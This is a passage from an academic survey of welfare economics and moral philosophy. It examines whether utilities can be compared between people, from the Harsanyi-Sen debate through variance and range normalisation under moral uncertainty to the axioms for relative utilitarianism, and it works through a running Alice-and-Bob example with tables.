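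### Whether "well-being" had a scale to begin with

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves (2016) defends Harsanyi without such a premise. She accepts that the theorem establishes at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, and replies only to the complaint that each person's utility may fail to measure their own well-being. She argues that whether it does is a substantive question only if "well-being" has a definite quantitative meaning of its own, which it probably didn't have when the early utilitarians wrote.

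Greaves's analogy is a room full of cubic packages. Everyone can tell which of two packages is bigger. Suppose someone asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but a narrower doorway is enough if it means twice the face area or twice the volume. In ordinary usage it could mean any of these, so the question has no answer until somebody chooses a meaning. On her view, Harsanyi made a choice of this kind for "well-being" and then showed that, given that choice, weighted utilitarianism follows from plausible conditions. Physicists did something similar when they defined "mass" as rest mass after relativity had split the older notion in two.

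A rival scale not based on expected utility would weaken this argument, and Greaves considers several. If well-being is happiness, we might count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states. But the number of levels need not match how much the difference matters, since there could be many levels between two states that seem close together. Nobody knows whether neuroscience will reveal a natural measure, such as the firing rate of some type of neuron. A third approach divides a life into components such as health, housing and education, and looks for a scale on which their contributions add up. It works only if the value of each component is independent of the others, which is not plausible. The expected-utility scale, by contrast, comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking, so it has some connection to how much each outcome matters.

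The reply is stronger for judgements about what is good for a person than for the person's own preferences. Greaves treats it as a platitude that $100 does more for someone on the breadline than for someone comfortably off. But a keen gambler's preferences may give each additional $100 more utility than the last. Calling that utility "well-being" would contradict the platitude, and a legitimate choice of meaning should settle only what was previously unsettled. Greaves can avoid the conflict because she applies the theorem to rankings of lotteries by how good they are for each person, and the gambler's risks may be bad for him. However, we don't observe that ranking when he places his bets.

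### Mixtures as part of the evidence

John Broome and Mathias Risse looked for the missing scale within expected-utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's original description includes a preference ranking and an operation that mixes two lotteries with given probabilities. The ranking alone permits any increasing transformation of the utilities. If the utilities must also represent mixing, and do so by averaging, only positive affine transformations are permitted.

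Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, agrees that he and Sen had ignored this feature of the theory, but denies that it provides a normatively compelling reason to treat utility as cardinal. The difficulty returns with the square roots of Bob's utilities. An even chance of R or Q has a utility of 5, the average of 10 and 0. On the scale of roots, R has 3.16, Q has 0 and the even chance has 2.24. We can still calculate the number for the mixture from the numbers for its parts, by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the root. This rule represents mixing as accurately as averaging does, and although averaging is simpler, its simplicity is not evidence about Bob's welfare.

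Another of Broome's proposals does lead to a cardinal scale, but Weymark shows that it relies on comparisons of preference strength as well as the expected-utility conditions. With such comparisons, we could ask whether Bob prefers R to S more strongly than he prefers S to P, and check whether the answer agrees with his utilities. Bob's choices between lotteries do not provide this information about the strength of his preferences.

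### Starting from a utilitarian who ignores risk

Fleurbaey and Mongin instead follow a hint in Sen's complaint that the theorem has no independent concept of utility to add up, and suppose that such a concept exists. A classical utilitarian, of the kind who wrote before expected-utility theory, ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of people's welfare. Each person's welfare puts these outcomes in the same order as that person's preferences, but need not match their expected-utility function in any other way. The decisive assumption is that the utilitarian's ranking can be extended to lotteries so that it meets Harsanyi's conditions.

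By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking comes from a weighted sum of utilities. For certain outcomes it must also agree with the sum of welfare. Write zᵢ for person i's welfare, fᵢ for the function that converts it into i's utility, and f for the function that converts total welfare into the observer's utility. Then

f(z₁ + … + zₙ) = b₁f₁(z₁) + … + bₙfₙ(zₙ).

If welfare levels can vary continuously and independently, this equation holds only when all the functions are straight lines. Each person's utility is then a positive affine transformation of their welfare, and any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions ranks options by a weighted sum of welfare.

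A weighted sum of utilities cannot match the utilitarian's ranking if utility is a curved function of welfare. Suppose again that Bob's utility is the square of his welfare and that Alice's utility equals hers. The utilitarian is indifferent between giving Alice 5 units of welfare and Bob 1, and giving Alice 4 and Bob 2, since both add up to 6. With weight a on Alice's utility and b on Bob's, this requires 5a + b = 4a + 4b, so a = 3b. The utilitarian is also indifferent between giving Alice 5 and Bob 2, and giving Alice 4 and Bob 3, which requires 5a + 4b = 4a + 9b, so a = 5b. No pair of positive weights satisfies both equations.

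The result depends on having enough outcomes to compare. If P, Q, R and S are the only outcomes, the sum of welfare in the table ranks them in that order. Adding Alice's and Bob's utilities with weights of 2 and 1 gives the same ranking, with totals of 22, 20, 10 and 4. The utilitarian's ranking therefore extends to lotteries in the required way, although Bob's welfare is still the square root of his utility. Fleurbaey and Mongin's main theorem avoids such cases by assuming a connected range of outcomes, such as the possible ways of dividing up goods.

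Where the range is rich enough, a utilitarian who thinks that Bob's welfare follows the square root of his utility must give up one of Harsanyi's conditions. The natural choice is to rank lotteries by expected total welfare, which violates the Pareto principle. In the earlier pair of lotteries, the mixture of P and S has an expected total of 9.06 and the mixture of Q and R has 8.29, so the utilitarian prefers the first although Alice and Bob are both indifferent. This position is coherent if one thinks that Bob's attitude to risk is a poor guide to what is good for him. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that one can reject the Pareto principle under risk, or the expected-utility conditions for the observer, but they argue that this disputes the theorem's premises, not its relevance to utilitarianism.

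Greaves rejects their approach because it presupposes a definite scale of welfare independent of expected utility, and she thinks there is none. But the two defences are compatible because they cover different cases. Harsanyi may adopt the expected-utility scale without contradicting anyone if no independent scale exists, and any independent scale that does exist must agree with expected utility wherever Fleurbaey and Mongin's assumptions hold. Neither defence makes the weights equal, and both require the Pareto principle for lotteries to rest on what is good for people, not merely on what they prefer.

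### People whose preferences are not precise

So far we have assumed that each person has a definite ranking of all lotteries. Thoma argues that real people are often "fuzzy". Someone choosing between a small flat near work and a larger one further away may have no settled view about how many extra square metres would make up for the longer commute. They may choose one flat today and the other tomorrow, or they may neither prefer one flat nor be indifferent between the two.

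Some welfare economists respond by replacing a person's inconsistent preferences with the precise ones the person would have if rational. Thoma calls the reasoning behind this the precision fallacy. She grants, for the sake of argument, that rationality requires precise preferences that fit expected utility. It does not follow that the person should adopt one particular set. Several may fit their attitudes equally well, and until the person settles on one, their welfare may be indeterminate.

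Thoma's version of the Allais problem shows how far apart the candidates can be. Many people prefer €250 million for certain to a gamble that pays nothing with probability 1%, €1.25 billion with probability 10% and the same €250 million otherwise. They also prefer a 10% chance of €1.25 billion to an 11% chance of €250 million. To become consistent, they must reverse one of these preferences. If nothing has utility 0 and €1.25 billion has utility 1, switching to the gamble in the first choice puts the utility of €250 million below 10/11, while switching to the 11% chance in the second puts it above 10/11. Thoma suspects that there is often no psychological fact about which change would more accurately reflect a person's attitude to risk.

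This limits what follows from uniqueness up to zero and unit, because the proof of uniqueness starts from one complete ranking of lotteries. Suppose Bob's attitudes imply only that S is as good as some chance of R between 30% and 50%, with Q otherwise. If Q is at 0 and R at 10, S could be at 3, at 5 or anywhere between. No change of zero and unit turns a utility function with S at 3 into one with S at 5, because a change that keeps Q at 0 and R at 10 leaves every other value the same too. The two functions therefore belong to different utility classes, and a fuzzy Bob has a whole set of such classes.

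Statements that survive a change of scale may therefore still lack a definite truth value. Bob gains 8 times as much utility going from P to R as going from P to S on the first list, but 2.67 times as much on the second. R is better than S on both lists. Normalising does not remove the indeterminacy, because it picks one version from each class but does not pick one class from the set. Range normalisation would still put S anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5.

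Choosing precise preferences also does not necessarily make welfare precise. If Bob settles on 40% arbitrarily, just to keep his choices consistent, his underlying desires may be as vague as before. His utility class is then unique, but Sen's question about whether it measures his welfare becomes harder to answer, because the class partly reflects an arbitrary decision.

Thoma thinks economists can proceed in two ways. They can use methods that leave some welfare comparisons open, such as Bernheim and Rangel's 2009 framework, which yields a definite ranking only where a person's choices are consistent across contexts. Or they can settle the open comparisons by appeal to something other than the person's own attitudes, such as health, and say so openly. Harsanyi's theorem can accommodate the first approach. Mongin and Pivato report that Danan, Gajdos and Tallon have extended it to incomplete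 preferences by giving each individual and the observer a set of utility functions, with weighted sums linking the observer's set to the individuals' sets.

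## Which feature of each utility function to make equal

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much a unit of Bob's utility should count relative to a unit of Alice's. A normalisation determines this by making some feature of their utility functions equal, such as the difference in utility between the best and worst options. This feature is called the scale measure, and different scale measures can select different options.

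### One number decides between P and R

If we divide Alice's utilities by her scale measure s_A and Bob's by s_B, moving from P to R costs Alice 10/s_A and gains Bob 8/s_B. R therefore has the larger total when 8/s_B exceeds 10/s_A, which is when

s_A / s_B > 1.25.

This ratio serves as k, the factor by which we multiplied Bob's original numbers when we first added them to Alice's. The table lists the ratio for six scale measures.

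| Scale measure | Alice | Bob | Ratio | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum minus mean | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | P |
| Range | 10 | 10 | 1 | P |
| Mean minus minimum | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | tie |
| Mean absolute difference | 6.67 | 5.33 | 1.25 | tie |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 3.74 | 1.34 | R |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 5 | 3 | 1.67 | R |

The ties depend on the particular numbers chosen. If Bob's utility for S were 5 instead of 4, P would win under both of those schemes, and if it were 3, R would win.

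All six scale measures pass the invariance test, so to choose between them we need to know what the normalisation is for. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli introduced two of them to show that the choice is arbitrary, not to recommend them. Sen's variant sets the worst option to 0 and divides by the sum of the utilities, which equalises the mean minus the minimum when everyone faces the same number of options. Sepielli asked why anyone should equalise the maximum and minimum rather than the maximum and the mean.

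### Three purposes

Aziz asks why researchers in voting and fair division use normalised utilities when people's real utilities are not normalised. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord distinguish three things a normalisation might do, each of which could answer his question.

Someone might use a normalisation to represent how people's utilities really compare. If they choose range normalisation, they are claiming that going from worst to best matters exactly as much to Alice as to Bob. To defend that claim, they need evidence from outside Alice's and Bob's preferences over lotteries, or an argument that the gap must be the same for everybody. A person who cares only mildly about everything would be a counterexample to that argument.

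A normalisation might instead give each person fair influence, even if their utilities really differ in scale. Suppose one person is a "utility monster", whose preferences are so strong that they outweigh everyone else's in any accurate sum. We might think it unfair for this person to decide every question, and so scale their utilities down before adding them. To justify this, we need an account of what influence is and a reason to equalise it when some people have more at stake.

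The remaining possibility is that there is no fact about how the utilities compare, but people still need a common scale to reach an agreement. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors mention range voting as an example. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes range voting as a system in which each voter gives every candidate a score between 0 and 1, and the candidate with the largest total wins. A scheme for this purpose has to be acceptable to the parties, but it doesn't have to reflect any fact about how their utilities compare.

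*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which treats cooperation between agents with different values as a bargaining problem, argues for choosing an agreement directly with a bargaining solution instead of adding normalised utilities. One difficulty with adding normalised utilities is that the result can leave someone no better off, or even worse off, than if talks broke down. Suppose again that a breakdown would give Bob 4 and Alice 0. Range normalisation selects P, which gives Bob only 2, so he would do better to walk away. Dividing by the standard deviation selects R, which gives Alice 0, so she gains nothing by agreeing. Unlike a bargaining solution, none of the six scale measures takes the breakdown outcome into account.

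### Theories with unusual shapes

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors defend variance normalisation, which gives every function the same variance. They mainly apply it to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory assigns every option a choice-worthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The person weights each theory's choice-worthiness by their credence (degree of belief) in that theory and picks the option with the largest expected choice-worthiness. As with Alice and Bob, the result depends on how we scale one theory's numbers relative to another's.

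A scale that looks natural can give one theory nearly all the influence. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism by the average. The two theories agree about worlds with one person, so we might give them the same numbers there. But in a world of eight billion people, raising everyone's well-being by 1 then counts for eight billion on the total view and 1 on the average view. Someone nearly certain of the average view would still have to follow the total view in almost every decision that affects the size of the population. If we instead give the two theories the same numbers for worlds with an enormous population, such as 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view dominates.

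To avoid this, the paper proposes a principle of "equal say", under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over what the person does. It tests the six schemes on four kinds of theory. On a top-heavy theory, most options are close to the best and a few are terrible. A bottom-heavy theory is the reverse. A bipolar theory divides options into two groups, such as those that violate someone's rights and those that do not, with almost no difference in value within each group. On an outlier theory, most options are similar in value, but a few are extremely good and a few extremely bad.

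We can compare the schemes with a simple ten-option example of each kind of theory. The table shows the gap between the best and worst options under each scheme, as a multiple of the gap for the bipolar theory.

| Theory | Range | Max − mean | Mean − min | Standard deviation | Mean absolute difference | Deviation from median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar: five options at 0, five at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
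| Outlier: one at 0, eight at 0.5, one at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 2.78 | 5 |
| Top-heavy: one at 0, nine at 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.56 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 5 |
| Bottom-heavy: nine at 0, one at 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 5 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 5 |

Equalising the maximum minus the mean gives the top-heavy theory nine times the scale of the bottom-heavy one, and equalising the mean minus the minimum does the opposite. Each theory is the other turned upside down, so neither scheme seems to treat them equally. The other four schemes give both theories the same scale.

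Range normalisation gives all four theories the same gap between their best and worst options, which is also a mistake, according to the paper. Under the bipolar theory, more than half of all pairs of options differ by the full gap, while under the outlier theory only one of the 45 pairs does. The bipolar theory would therefore prevail in most decisions.

In the paper's example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which value ranges from that of ten billion lives of agony to that of ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. Under range normalisation, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as going from the best outcome to the worst is on the utilitarian one. If saving her family of four is worth 4 units on a utilitarian range of 20 billion, the case for lying is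 0.99 × 4/20,000,000,000, or about 0.0000000002, and the case against is 0.01. Under this normalisation, Sophie should therefore let her family die, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

The example counts heavily against using range normalisation to give theories equal say. It is less clear that variance normalisation fixes the problem. Suppose half of all options break an absolute rule, so that the absolutist theory's standard deviation is half its range. The lie is then right only if utilitarianism's standard deviation is below 198 lives. If even one option in a million differs from the rest by ten billion lives, that standard deviation is about ten million lives, and Sophie should still not lie under variance normalisation. The verdict therefore depends heavily on how often such extreme options occur.

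The paper calls its cases only suggestive. They give little guidance on choosing between the last three columns of the table. To help with that choice, the paper offers two mathematical accounts of equal say.

### Equal say as distance from indifference

A theory whose utility function is uniform, giving every option the same number, has no influence on a decision. Scaling down another theory's utilities moves its function closer to a uniform one and reduces its influence, so we might measure a theory's influence by the distance from its utility function to the nearest uniform one.

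With n options, a utility function is a point in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each option. The uniform functions form a diagonal line. For Bob's (2, 0, 10, 4), the nearest point on that line is (4, 4, 4, 4), because his mean is 4. The straight-line distance between the two points is the square root of 4 + 16 + 36 + 0, or 7.48. In general, this distance is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of n. Everyone faces the same n options, so equal distances mean equal standard deviations. Variance normalisation is therefore the only scheme that gives equal say in this sense.

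The result assumes that there are finitely many options, that each option counts equally, and that straight-line distance is the right measure. With a different distance measure, the same argument supports a different scheme.

| Way of measuring distance | Alice | Bob | Ratio | Scheme it supports | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10 | 7.48 | 1.34 | standard deviation | R |
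| Sum of the differences for all options | 20 | 12 | 1.67 | deviation from the median | R |
| Largest difference for any option | 5 | 5 | 1 | range | P |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they accept that it is not obviously correct. This symmetry is mathematically attractive, but it is a weak reason for deciding against Alice.

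### Equal say as voting power

The other account borrows its measure of voting power from the theory of elections. A person's voting power is the probability that their vote decides the result, assuming all the ways other people might vote are equally likely. Similarly, a moral theory's voting power is the probability that a little extra credence in it would change the decision.

Suppose a person's existing credences produce overall scores S for the options. Moving a small credence p to a theory T changes the scores to (1 − p)S + pT. If T ranks A above B by a gap of d, this moves A ahead of B only if B was leading by less than pd/(1 − p). When p is small, the probability of a lead that narrow is proportional to pd. The theory's chance of changing the decision therefore depends on its average gap between two options, so giving every theory the same chance requires equalising that average,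 which is the mean absolute difference.

Some decisions matter more than others. For a utilitarian, deciding whether a million people die is more important than deciding whether someone gets pricked with a pin. Let d be the gap in utility between two options on a given theory. The theory's chance of changing the decision is proportional to d, and the change is worth d on that theory, so the expected gain is proportional to d². The average of d² is proportional to the variance, so equalising the expected gain means equalising the variance.

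Both results assume that we don't know how credence is divided among the theories, so that no option is more likely than another to be ahead. They also assume that knowing one option is available gives us no information about which others are. The proofs need some technical conditions on the probabilities as well.

The argument for variance has a further difficulty, because we can't measure "what the change is worth" to a theory until we have chosen a scale for that theory. The paper measures gains with the same normalisation that it uses to make the decision, and proves that only variance normalisation then gives every theory the same expected gain. This makes the scheme self-consistent, but it doesn't show that a gain of 1 on one theory's scale matters as much as a gain of 1 on another's.

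The paper concludes that variance normalisation is the best scheme because both accounts support it in the form the paper considers most natural. But in each account, this result depends on one debatable choice. If we measure distance by the largest difference, P beats R, and if we ignore the size of the gains, P and R tie.

### Whether theories can be treated unfairly

Someone might object that we owe fairness to people and cannot wrong a theory. Too little credence in Kantianism may be a mistake about the evidence, but if a decision is unimportant according to Kantianism, we should represent it that way. On this view, the stakes are higher under some theories than others, and equalising the theories' influence misrepresents them.

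The paper replies by separating the three purposes. Its authors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. Even if it has none, a person might still rescale the theories so that one they give almost no credence doesn't determine every decision. And if there is no fact about how the theories compare, the person needs some principled scale to choose at all, and equal say is a reasonable basis for one.

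This answer makes the argument for variance normalisation depend on what the normalisation is for. It gives no reason to think that Alice's standard deviation and Bob's are really the same size. For people, too, equal influence may be the wrong kind of fairness, because it takes no account of how much each person has at stake, and neither do the bargaining solutions.

### Axioms for relative utilitarianism

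Economists have mostly studied relative utilitarianism, the sum of range-normalised utilities. Their main argument for it starts from Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which a group's ranking of two options must depend only on how each person ranks those two.

Relative utilitarianism violates this condition. If Q's utility for Alice rose from 10 to 20, P would fall from 1 to 0.5 on her normalised scale. R would then beat P by 1 to 0.7, although she and Bob would still rank P and R as before. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) regard some such violation as unavoidable. If preferences are our only evidence, we can tell how strongly Alice prefers P to R only by comparing both with something else.

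Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's axioms and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weaker ones. They describe the main change as dropping the requirement that the group's preferences ignore how intense individual preferences are.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler version of the argument. They imagine a planner who ranks lotteries for a group and who meets the Pareto principle and the expected-utility conditions. The planner's choices reveal an exchange rate between any two people: how much probability one person would have to lose of their best option, with their worst taking its place, to balance a small gain of the same kind for the other. Three axioms force this rate to be 1:

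- Separability: the rate between two people depends only on their own preferences, so each person's weight cannot depend on anyone else's.
- Invariance: the rate stays the same if people change their minds only about redundant options, which are those that everyone finds exactly as good as some lottery over the others.
- Anonymity: the planner treats everyone alike.

Separability prevents the planner from protecting a minority by giving extra weight to people with unusual preferences. Given enough options, invariance also prevents the planner from giving less weight to people with bad taste. Each person's weight must then be constant, and anonymity makes the weights equal. The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, and it does not cover some combinations of preferences.

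The result favours the range over the standard deviation because of the invariance axiom. Suppose Alice and Bob have a fifth option, T, which they both find as good as an even chance of Q or R, and then both come to find as good as a 90% chance of Q and a 10% chance of R. Neither person's range changes, but the ratio of Alice's standard deviation to Bob's rises from 1.327 to 1.336. Variance normalisation would therefore change the exchange rate between them slightly, which would violate the axiom. Someone who finds equal variance fair would presumably reject the axiom.

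Börgers and Choo describe what a planner's choices would reveal if those choices met their axioms, but they do not defend the axioms as moral principles. They also correct Dhillon and Mertens's claim that their monotonicity axiom implies separability. Without a further continuity axiom, Dhillon and Mertens's conditions would let a person's weight depend on how many others share their preferences.

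These arguments relate the group's ranking to many possible combinations of individual preferences. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) also takes this approach but lets people have different beliefs about what will happen. One of its axioms requires that if a person's preferences change in favour of an act, society's do too.

### Karni and Weymark's impartiality axiom

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, need only people's actual preferences. They define the strength of a person's preference for one lottery over another as the difference between the two lotteries' range-normalised utilities for that person. Each of these utilities is a matching probability, so the difference is how much of their chance of getting their best option, rather than their worst, the person would give up to have the better lottery.

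When two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two lotteries, and everyone else is indifferent, the impartiality axiom requires the observer who ranks options for the group to be indifferent too. Karni and Weymark prove that, given Harsanyi's conditions, including Independent Prospects, this axiom holds exactly when the observer uses relative utilitarianism.

We can see the effect for Alice and Bob without the full theorem. Q is Alice's best option and Bob's worst, and R is the reverse. Alice therefore prefers Q to R with a strength of 1, and Bob prefers R to Q with a strength of 1, so the observer must be indifferent between Q and R. P is better than Q for Bob and no worse for Alice, so by the Pareto principle the observer prefers P to Q, and therefore also prefers P to R.

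The theorem's proof uses pairs like Q and R to fix the weights. Harsanyi's theorem gives positive weights for the range-normalised utilities. When two people's preferences conflict with equal strength d, the observer is indifferent, so one person's weight times d equals the other's weight times d, and the weights are equal. Independent Prospects guarantees that such a conflict exists for every pair of people.

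The proof favours the range because of how it defines strength of preference, not because of impartiality alone. If we measured strength in standard deviations instead, the same axiom and proof would lead to variance normalisation. Alice's preference for Q over R would then have a strength of 2 and Bob's opposite preference a strength of 2.67, so the observer would prefer R to Q.

Karni and Weymark acknowledge that they assume comparability instead of deriving it. They call it a normative judgement that their measure is the right one for comparing gains and losses between people. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that treating people as having an equal capacity for satisfaction was an ethical principle that science could not demonstrate. If there were an objective measure of well-being, it would be unlikely to match their scale for everyone. They reply to this objection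 that we might not want a rule that favours people with a greater capacity for well-being.

They also give three reasons for measuring strength by differences in probability: these differences are a natural measure, they make expected utilities easy to calculate, and two equally strong opposing preferences remain equally strong when we mix the lotteries with each other. They admit that all three are contentious. All three are also reasons for strength to follow the expected-utility scale, which variance normalisation uses too. They do not claim a compelling argument for using relative utilitarianism in collective decisions, and they note that adding an option can reverse its ranking of two others.

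### Hausman's argument for the zero–one rule

Range normalisation is also called the zero–one rule. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (1995) argues that the rule needs no appeal to fairness. He thinks that if well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, the rule is the only way to compare people's well-being.

He first supposes that Ira and Jill have each ended up with the outcome they like least. Neither has any preference satisfied to any extent, so Jill's preferences can't be less satisfied than Ira's. Claiming that her worst outcome is worse than his therefore relies on some other idea of well-being, such as how she feels. Similarly, two people who each have what they most want are equally well satisfied.

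Hausman also asks us to suppose that Jill's preferences become identical to Ira's without affecting how well off she is. If she was at the bottom of her old ranking and is now at the bottom of Ira's, saying that the two positions differ in welfare would imply that her welfare both changed and stayed the same.

The argument works only for bounded utility functions, because it compares the top and bottom of each person's scale, and an unbounded scale lacks at least one of them. That scale also covers the person's whole ranking, including everything they have ever conceived of, not just the options in a particular decision. As a result, people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off than people who are not.

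Hausman sees consequences like this as a reason to give up the preference theory. He argues that morality requires comparisons between people, and that the theory allows only one way to make them, which gives implausible answers. In a forum discussion of Hausman's paper, one participant objected that the rule makes taking a bacterium from its worst state to its best as good as doing the same for a human. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally.

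Cotton-Barratt and colleagues respond in a footnote that Hausman's claim of uniqueness is clearly false, given the other statistical schemes. They are right that other consistent schemes exist, but Hausman's argument is about what those schemes could measure. Variance normalisation puts Bob's best option 2.67 above his worst and Alice's 2 above hers. If preference satisfaction is all that matters and everyone's satisfaction runs from none to complete, Hausman can ask what Bob's extra 0.67 consists of. A defender of variance normalisation can answer that the method serves fairness, or that well-being involves more than preference satisfaction. Neither answer fits the claim that variance normalisation measures how satisfied people are.

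Weintraub (1996), in a critical note with the same title, argues that Hausman's arguments for the zero–one rule fail. She adds that rejecting every theory of well-being that does not allow ethically acceptable comparisons would mean rejecting other plausible theories too. Even if Hausman is right about the top and bottom, his rule works only if expected utility also measures how satisfied people are in between, and Sen questioned whether it does.

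### Money, effort and other shared units

Another approach is to measure both people's preferences by how much they would give up of something they both have, such as money or effort. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, a post by Armstrong, describes most of the statistical schemes this way. The range is what you would pay to take control of a decision away from an enemy who wants whatever you want least. The maximum minus the mean is what you would pay to take over from someone choosing at random, and the mean minus the minimum is what you would pay to have the random chooser replace the enemy. The mean absolute difference is what you would pay to get the better of two outcomes drawn at random.

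Variance normalisation does not fit this description, because it depends on squared utilities. Armstrong does not treat this as a reason to reject it.

A commenter asked what it means to "pay utility". Another answered that it means accepting a loss outside the decision to get a better result inside it, and that people often state the amount in dollars. If Alice and Bob each pay in their own utility, both would pay 10 to get their best option instead of their worst, but we still don't know how her 10 compares with his. We can compare the payments only if they are in something both people have.

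Suppose we compare how many hours of tedious work each person would do to get the option they prefer, and that an hour lowers Alice's utility by 1 on her original scale and Bob's by 0.5 on his. Alice would work up to 10 hours to get P instead of R, and Bob would work up to 16 to get R instead of P, so R wins. If an hour lowers Bob's utility by 1, he would work only up to 8 hours, and P wins. The scale measure here is the utility each person loses per hour of work and, as with the other scale measures, R wins when Alice's is more than 1.25 times Bob's.

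Counting hours assumes that an hour of work is equally bad for both people. If Alice is ill and finds the work exhausting, she will offer fewer hours, even for something she badly needs. Adding up dollar offers similarly favours the rich, because a rich person may offer more than a poor person for something that matters less to them. Fleurbaey and Zuber's poverty-line scale avoids comparing rich people's dollars with poor people's, but it assumes that an extra dollar matters equally to everyone at that line.

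The choice of shared good can also make an enormous difference. Suppose someone gives equal credence to the view that a human life is worth the same as a chicken's and the view that it is worth a million times as much. If a human life has the value 1 on both views, a chicken's life has an average value of about one half, so a human life is worth about two chickens' lives. If a chicken's life has the value 1 on both views, a human life has an average value of about 500,000 chickens' lives.

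In the nineteenth century, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as a unit. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) argue that economists who want to rely on choices can do something similar. They think real consumers' choices contain more information than the textbook model assumes, and enough, at least in principle, to compare differences in utility between people scientifically. According to Karni and Weymark, Argenziano and Gilboa's theory uses just-noticeable differences. If experiments could count how many noticeable steps separate P and R for each person, the ratio of Alice's scale to Bob's would have an empirical basis. But adding up the steps would still require assuming that one noticeable step matters as much to Alice as to Bob, and a person with sharper senses may simply notice more steps.

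### Why agreement between people may not help

People who know each other well often agree about whose preference is stronger. A husband may give up an evening out because he and his wife agree that she cares more about staying in than he does about going out. The economist Ian Little thought it absurd to doubt such judgements altogether, since we learn about other people's states of mind from what they do and say. If this kind of agreement showed how utilities really compare, we could use it to choose a scale.

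*How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability of Utility* (Narens and Luce, 1983) shows that complete agreement is possible without any such fact. In its model, each person has a utility function and an estimate of the other person's. When Alice compares an outcome for herself with an outcome for Bob, she uses her own utility function for her outcome and her estimate of Bob's for his. Bob does the same.

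Suppose Alice's model multiplies Bob's original numbers by 2, and Bob's model divides hers by 2. Alice compares her 10 for P with an estimate of 20 for Bob's R, and concludes that R means more to him than P does to her. Bob compares his 10 for R with an estimate of 5 for her P, and concludes the same. They will agree in every other comparison too. They would also always agree if the factor were 1, but they would then conclude that P means as much to her as R does to him. They would still agree if any increasing function replaced the multiplication, as long as the other person's model used its inverse.

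Asking about joint outcomes does not remove this freedom. Suppose Alice and Bob also add up their two utilities to judge, for example, whether P for both of them is better overall than R for both. If they agree about all of these comparisons as well, and the utilities cover every real number, each person's model of the other must be a positive affine transformation of the other's true function. Any such transformation works, as long as the other person's model reverses it. They can therefore agree that P is better overall if the factor is 1, or that R is if the factor is 2. Narens and Luce also construct a more complicated way of combining utilities that allows only one model, but its results depend on arbitrary features of the scale, so they doubt that it could support a real comparison.

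How two people arrive at a factor may depend on accidents of their history. One of them might announce a set of comparisons that the other accepts. In a model by Narens and Luce, two people adjust their views as they gain experience, and the views they end up with depend on the order of their experiences. Narens and Luce conjecture that this dependence is common.

Narens and Luce propose a test involving a third person, Carol. Suppose each pair agrees on a rate between their units without the third person's influence. Alice and Bob agree that one of Bob's units is worth two of Alice's, and Bob and Carol agree that one of Carol's is worth three of Bob's. If these rates describe real facts about the three people, Alice and Carol should have agreed that one of Carol's units is worth six of Alice's. Narens and Luce predict that such rates will usually be inconsistent. Their evidence is the anecdotal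 observation that most people have introduced two friends whom they expected to get on and watched them quarrel.

A failure would show that at least one pair's agreement did not reflect the facts, but there could still be facts. A success would not be conclusive either, since three people from the same culture might share a convention about whose wishes count for more. These doubts matter little for reaching a workable agreement. If Alice and Bob have both settled on a factor of 2, they have a common scale and can use it to choose R, even if the scale reflects nothing beyond their agreement.

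## Over which options that feature is measured

The scale measures compared so far all used the same four options, P, Q, R and S. A range or a standard deviation describes a utility function over a particular set of options. Changing that set can change the group's choice between P and R even when nobody's preferences change.

### Adding an option and listing one twice

Suppose there is a fifth option, T, worth −10 to Alice and 0 to Bob. Nobody would choose it, because Q is better for Alice and just as good for Bob. The table gives the range-normalised utilities with T included.

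| | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1 | **1.5** | 0.9 | 0 |

Without T, P won by 1.2 to 1. Adding T doubles Alice's range from 10 to 20, which halves her normalised gap between P and R, so R wins. A less bad option could also change the winner. P and R tie when Alice's scale measure is 1.25 times Bob's, so any option worth less than −2.5 to Alice would put R ahead, provided it left Bob's range at 10.

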